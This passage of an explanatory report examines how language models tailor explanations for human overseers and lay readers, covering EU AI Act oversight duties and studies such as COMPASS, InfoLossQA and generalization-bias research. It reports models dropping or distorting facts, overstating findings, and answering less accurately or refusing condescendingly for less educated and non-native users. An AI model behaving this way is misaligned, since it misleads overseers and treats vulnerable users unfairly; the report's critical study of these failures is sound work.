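- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
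- interrupt it safely

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, including those in hiring and education, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

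A shortened explanation could probably meet both articles. Neither sets a minimum length for individual messages, and Article 13 requires concise instructions. A message could leave out a definition, or a limitation that always applies, if the overseer already knows it from the instructions or training. The Act also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, so a provider can expect them to know some things in advance.

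But the instructions can't include a fact that arises only in a particular case. If a hiring program ranks an applicant low because it failed to read one page of a CV, the overseer can't learn that from a manual. If the program shows a short message that doesn't mention the unread page, even an expert would find it hard to detect the anomaly or interpret the ranking correctly. Putting that fact behind a click might not be enough either, if nothing in the visible message gives the overseer a reason to look.

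A long explanation doesn't guarantee compliance with Article 14. The article names automation bias, and the full explanations in the Tatasciore experiments made people more inclined to agree. A provider could test the long and short versions by planting wrong recommendations among correct ones and measuring the share of wrong ones that overseers reject. If shortening the message reduced that share from 81% to 55%, as happened between the highest and lowest levels in the Mercado experiment, the provider would struggle to argue that the short version still enabled people to detect the system's mistakes.

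## Language models that rewrite explanations for a stated reader

A large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, can produce a long or a short explanation on request, so a provider who wants to test one against the other no longer has to write both. The designer describes the reader in the prompt (the text the model receives), for example by adding "for a tenant who has never lived with a heat pump". This takes a minute, whereas Janarthanam and Lemon had to record real users, build simulated ones and run thousands of conversations before their program could choose suitable words for 13 objects.

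But the designer gives up some control. In most of the earlier systems, people wrote the messages, or at least their templates, in advance. A language model composes a new message each time, so the designer can't know beforehand which facts it will keep.

### Naming the reader's level of education

*ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest method, stating the reader's education in the prompt. GPT-4 answered 400 "why" questions for three kinds of adult: those with only elementary schooling, those with a high-school education and those with a graduate degree. Three raters then read each explanation, without knowing whom it was for, and judged which education level it suited.

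The majority picked the intended level about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. For 40 of the questions, the researchers also searched the web for explanations at each level, and raters placed 79% of those correctly. The comparison slightly favours the web explanations, because their style alone would have helped the raters. The elementary ones came from a forum where people ask for simple answers, and the graduate ones came from research papers.

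Raters thought that most of GPT-4's explanations were for high-school readers. The Flesch reading-ease formula points the same way:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Short words and short sentences raise the score. Text for eleven-year-olds usually scores 90 or more, and difficult academic prose less than 30. GPT-4's explanations averaged 53.8 for elementary readers, 45.5 for high-school readers and 34.7 for graduates. They got harder as the reader's level rose, but even those for elementary readers were, on average, about as hard as a high-school textbook. Scores differed somewhat more between levels for small versions of Llama and Qwen, and hardly at all for a small DeepSeek model (34.4, 34.6 and 31.0).

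An explanation can be pitched at the right level and still teach the reader nothing. In a second study, Joshi and colleagues asked adults from each background whether an explanation introduced something new and whether it connected with what they already knew. They counted it as informative only if it did both. The study used GPT-4 explanations that raters had already matched to the right level, which favored GPT-4, but the web explanations were still 20% more informative in relative terms. Among people with physics degrees, the graduate version was informative in only 19% of cases.

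Education is also only a rough guide to what someone knows. A psychologist with a doctorate, for example, may need an answer written at a high-school level to a question about light.

The 50% score in this study comes from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, but a similar test with a 2025 model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave similar results.

### Revising the prompt after feedback

That test was part of the evaluation of COMPASS, a system that changes its prompts as it learns which explanations people accept. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, which is designed to explain plans made by other software. In the construction case, three robots and a human worker must prepare foundations, lay wiring, fit pipes and finish rooms. A planning program searches for low-cost plans with at least a 95% chance of success. The agriculture case also involves a team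 of robots and people. COMPASS distinguishes three kinds of reader: AI experts, domain experts in finance or administration, and non-experts.

The prompt is a template with four blanks. One is for the reader's profile, and the others set the level of detail (high or summary), the tone (technical or casual) and the format (step-by-step list, paragraph or bullet points). COMPASS fills in the blanks and sends the prompt to a language model together with the plan. The reader can then accept the explanation, reject it or give no feedback. For each profile, COMPASS counts how often people have accepted and rejected each option, and estimates its chance of acceptance:

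r = (accepted + 1) ÷ (accepted + rejected + 2)

It then calculates what the option is worth:

value = 5 + 15 × κ × r^0.88

Here κ is 1 if the option suits the reader's current state of mind, 0.75 if it partly suits it and 0.5 if it doesn't. In the paper's demonstration, AI experts have accepted paragraphs 29 times and rejected them 8 times, which makes *r* 0.77 and the value of a paragraph 16.9 for a reader it suits. After more feedback, the counts are 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, so the value falls to 11.3 and COMPASS switches to a step-by-step list.

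COMPASS can't observe a reader's state of mind directly, so it uses probabilities, as the board-game tutor did. In an invented example, AI experts accept detailed explanations 80% of the time and summaries 60% of the time, and detail suits attentive readers while summaries suit tired ones. If a reader has a 70% chance of being attentive, the detailed version is worth 15.5 on average and the summary 11.2. If that chance drops to 20% at the end of a long day, the summary is worth more, at 13.6 compared with 12.4 for the detailed version.

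COMPASS would need another program to estimate attention from evidence such as eye movements or heart rate. Vázquez and colleagues assume that such a program is available and didn't build one.

The formula rewards only acceptance, which is a bigger concern for supervision. A tired supervisor may accept a summary that leaves out the reason to reject the plan. The preference-based system that Silva and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

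### What readers of the adapted plans reported

In the user study, which was simpler than this loop, 32 people each read an explanation written with the settings COMPASS had chosen for their profile. They then picked the level of detail, tone and format they preferred, and the language model wrote a second version to match. The study didn't estimate anyone's attention or learn from a series of acceptances and rejections.

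Participants rated the detail, tone and format of both versions from 1 to 5. The table shows how many of these ratings rose, stayed the same or fell.

| | Rose | Same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction, 13 non-experts | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| Construction, 15 AI experts | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| Construction, 4 domain experts | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Agriculture, 13 non-experts | 17 | 15 | 7 |
| Agriculture, 15 AI experts | 24 | 10 | 11 |
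| Agriculture, 4 domain experts | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The changes in ratings are hard to interpret because the two sets of ratings came from different questions. For example, people first rated how appropriate the tone was, and later whether the new tone was better. Someone who found both versions perfect might reasonably answer 5 and then 3, which would appear in the table as a fall. This could explain the domain experts' results in the construction case, where all four had given the first version's tone the top mark.

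The evidence on understanding comes from one question about whether the new explanation helped people understand the plan better. Most answered between 3 and 5 out of 5. Vázquez and colleagues conclude that adaptive explanations improve understanding, but they didn't test anyone's understanding. Reading about the same plan a second time would probably help even if the style hadn't changed.

The settings didn't always have the intended effect either. Of the 19 people who received a construction explanation written "in high detail", 12 described it as a summary.

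Five other people, all computer scientists, then tried to identify the intended reader of 72 explanations. They were right 49.8% of the time for construction and 62.4% for agriculture, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They correctly identified only 36.7% of the explanations for non-experts in the construction case and 23.3% in the agriculture case. If a computer scientist can't tell that an explanation is for non-experts, it probably hasn't changed enough to help those readers.

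Part of the reason is that the 72 explanations covered every combination of settings, so half of those for non-experts had a technical tone that COMPASS might never have chosen for them. The template also told the model to explain the "Pareto front" to every reader, although most non-experts don't need the term. The Pareto front is the set of plans for which no alternative is both cheaper and more likely to succeed.

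### Remembering earlier explanations

A profile describes a group, but a robot that works with the same nurse for months could keep track of what it has already explained to her. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025) designed this kind of memory for a kitchen robot and for a robot that patrols a rehabilitation unit and sends alerts to staff phones.

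After each explanation, a language model lists what the user should have learned from it, in short statements such as "The robot can be obstructed by obstacles". The system stores each statement with the date and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Statements with similar meanings have similar numbers, so when the user asks something new, the system can look for related statements. It then estimates the chance that the user still remembers each one:

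P = e^(−λt)

Here *t* is the time since the explanation and λ is the speed of forgetting. If λ were 0.02 per day, for example, the chance would be 87% after a week and 55% after a month. The system combines these chances with how closely the statements match to pick one of four instructions for the language model, which range from giving a complete explanation to giving a single sentence.

The hard part is finding the right statements. Gebellí and colleagues tried searching with the user's question, a log of what the robot had just done, or a full draft of the explanation. In the last method, the language model first writes an explanation as if for a newcomer, then is prompted to shorten it only if the search finds something related. They also tried using the whole memory without a search.

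They tested the methods on simulated conversations, with 140 runs for each combination. Explanations for a user with an empty memory averaged 509 characters. The table shows how much shorter the explanations were one week after an earlier conversation, using the middle of three thresholds for how closely a statement had to match.

| What the system searched with | Topic it had explained before | New topic |
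|---|---|---|
| No search, whole memory used | 66% shorter | 65% shorter |
| The user's question | 35% | 32% |
| The robot's log | 46% | 26% |
| A full draft explanation | 39% | 3% |

In the first row, the robot under-informed a user who asked about something entirely new. It gave them about a third of the explanation a newcomer would have received, because it had once told them about something else. The question isn't much use for searching because the same question can have different answers. For example, a robot may fail to pick up an apple because the apple is out of reach or because the robot hasn't seen it.

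With the draft method, 94% of the statements the system found were relevant, but it found only half of the relevant ones, so it often repeated things the user had already heard. Repetition is probably a better mistake than leaving out too much, as the cooking robot experiments suggested. After a month, the draft method shortened explanations of familiar topics by 26% and of new topics by 4%.

No real user took part, so the figures don't measure whether anyone understood the shorter versions. The memory also counts everything the robot has explained as learned by the user, although a busy nurse may have dismissed the message unread. Length doesn't show what the model cut either, and a nurse who knows that closed doors trigger an alarm still needs to hear which door is closed now. Gebellí and colleagues checked a tenth of the explanations by hand and found them truthful and adequate about the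 cause. They plan a long-term study with users.

An agent can shorten what the user has probably heard before. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes a complementary approach, in which a robot picks out the fact the user is least likely to know. In the paper's example, a household robot puts a birthday cake on the patio and its owner asks why. The cake has to stay cool, it is too big for the fridge, and the patio is cold today. The owner told the robot about the cake, so saying that it has to stay cool would not help. If the robot has evidence that the owner also knows about the fridge but none that they have been outside, it should say that the patio is cold.

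The robot judges what the user knows from its record of past interactions. The evidence that the user knows a fact is strong if the user stated it, weaker if the user was in a position to notice it, and weaker still if the robot only acted on it before without the user objecting. This robot needs only a "why" question from the user, whereas the rover that explained its route needed its operator to propose another plan.

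Spillner and colleagues' proposal is for robots that reason with explicit facts and rules, and they didn't test it. They point out that several facts may have no support, in which case the robot would have to guess. They also say that medical and legal uses may need explanations that are complete or the same for everyone. A supervisor could need that too, since the fact newest to her may not be the one that should make her step in.

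### Simpler words, fewer facts and wrong facts

A language model asked for a simpler explanation can change the text in three very different ways. Suppose the heat-pump program has this message for an engineer: "Defrost cycle, 8 min. Fourth this hour; normal maximum is one. Suspect sensor fault." The model might rewrite it for the tenant in any of these ways.

| Change | Message to the tenant |
|---|---|
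| Simpler wording | The system is melting ice on the outdoor unit, which takes eight minutes. It has done this four times in the past hour instead of once at most, so a sensor may be broken. |
| Fewer facts | The system is melting ice on the outdoor unit. This takes eight minutes. |
| Wrong fact | The system is melting ice on the outdoor unit. This is normal and takes eight minutes. |

Only the first message is harmless by design, because it keeps every fact the tenant could act on. The second is true but gives the tenant no reason to call anyone. The third tells the tenant not to worry about a fault. All three are easier to read than the original, so a designer who checks only readability can't tell them apart.

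In *InfoLossQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) measured the information lost when GPT-4 simplified 104 summaries of medical trials. They asked trained annotators to imagine a patient who might benefit from understanding the trial. For each loss that might matter to that patient, the annotators wrote a question that the simplified text no longer answered. Two annotators worked separately on each text, producing 1,000 questions in total, or nearly five per person per text.

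The model had left the information out completely in 25.9% of cases and made it too vague in the other 74.1%. The simplified texts were only about 13% shorter than the originals, so a reader couldn't have guessed from their length that much was missing. The largest share of the losses, 41.7%, came from the methods sections, and only 3.5% came from the conclusions. A patient who just wants the result might not mind, but someone deciding whether to trust it needs to know what the treatment was and who received it.

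Vague wording can also make a statement false. One trial found that arm exercise combined with electrical stimulation of the legs improved "brachial artery endothelial function", or how well the main artery of the arm widens. GPT-4 changed this to "arm function". Trienes and colleagues class the change as an oversimplification, but a patient would probably think that the treatment makes arms stronger or easier to move, which is a different claim. On the Flesch formula, where higher scores mean easier reading, "It can improve brachial artery endothelial function" scores about −6 and "It can improve arm function" about 83, so the wrong version scores far better.

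A second language model might catch such losses, but the models that Trienes and colleagues tried in 2024 couldn't reliably. Even the human annotators agreed only moderately about which sentences had lost information, probably because patients want to know different things.

### Summaries that claim more than their source

A summary can also make broader claims than its source when nobody has asked for simpler language. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three kinds of broad claim: statements about a whole category of people or things without any quantity, results given in the present tense instead of the past, and recommendations. For example, one trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled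 blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". It left out the dose, the duration and the placebo, and added a claim about safety that wasn't in the trial's stated conclusion.

In March 2025, the researchers had the newer models summarize 100 medical abstracts. The next table shows the share of summaries that contained at least one broad claim. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves contained such a claim.

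| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made broad claims more likely in every model tested with and without that request, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of an elephant think of one. The odds of a broad claim were 76% lower when the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, was set to zero rather than 0.7.

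They recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but the evidence doesn't support treating Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 differently. With Claude, the share of texts with broad claims rose from 20% to 40%, which just missed significance (p = 0.064). With ChatGPT-4.5, the share was 41%, which was significantly worse than the originals (p = 0.047).

These percentages also aren't error rates, because a broad claim may well be true. For example, they count a change from "coffee did not cause extra heartbeats" to "coffee does not cause extra heartbeats". Still, doctors who write summaries for other doctors avoided most such changes. On full articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times higher for the language models than for these doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't name a reader in their prompts, so their results don't show whether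 asking a model to write for a beginner makes the problem worse.

An explanation can also repeat a mistake from an earlier step. COMPASS uses a language model to turn a written description of the building site into a file for the planning program. The planner found a plan for only 4 of 20 versions of the site with files from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but for all 20 with files from DeepSeek-V3.2. Vázquez and colleagues attribute the failures to incomplete descriptions, such as one in which nobody at the site could do the finishing work. If all three models had the same descriptions, DeepSeek may have filled the gaps by adding a skill that a worker didn't have. An accurate explanation of the resulting plan would then describe work that can't happen, and a supervisor couldn't tell this from the explanation.

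### When the answer changes with the reader

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether models choose different answers to factual questions depending on who is asking. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions about science and 817 about common misconceptions. Before each question, the prompt gave a short biography of the supposed user, which varied their education, English proficiency and country. A user's education might affect how a model should explain a fact, but here the models only had to choose the correct answer, which was the same for every user.

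On the misconception questions, all three models gave significantly fewer correct answers when the prompt described a less educated user than when it had no biography. They also did worse for users who weren't native English speakers, and the drop was largest for users in both groups. On the science questions, Claude was significantly less accurate for less educated users, while GPT-4's small drop could have been due to chance.

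Claude declined to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when it was given no user biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused such users no more often than anyone else. The researchers judged 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. In one refusal, Claude wrote that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although it answered the same question correctly for other users.

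Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human feedback during training may have contributed, though they didn't test this. If raters who know little about a subject prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, a model could learn to give such answers to people who seem uninformed. Language models wrote most of the biographies, which the researchers acknowledge were caricatures, so the effect on real users may be smaller.

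The percentages date from the spring of 2024, and the three companies have since replaced all of these models. The test method is still useful for any system that puts a reader profile in its prompt. A developer can ask the same question with several reader profiles and compare the facts in the answers, including any warnings.

The order of the steps may matter too. In the 2024 test, the model read the biography before it chose an answer. In the draft method that Gebellí and colleagues used, the model writes the full explanation before it receives any information about the user. The user's background therefore can't change the answer at that stage, although the model can still leave something out when it responds to the second prompt. If the system keeps the draft, a supervisor can read it, and a developer can check the short version against it for missing facts.
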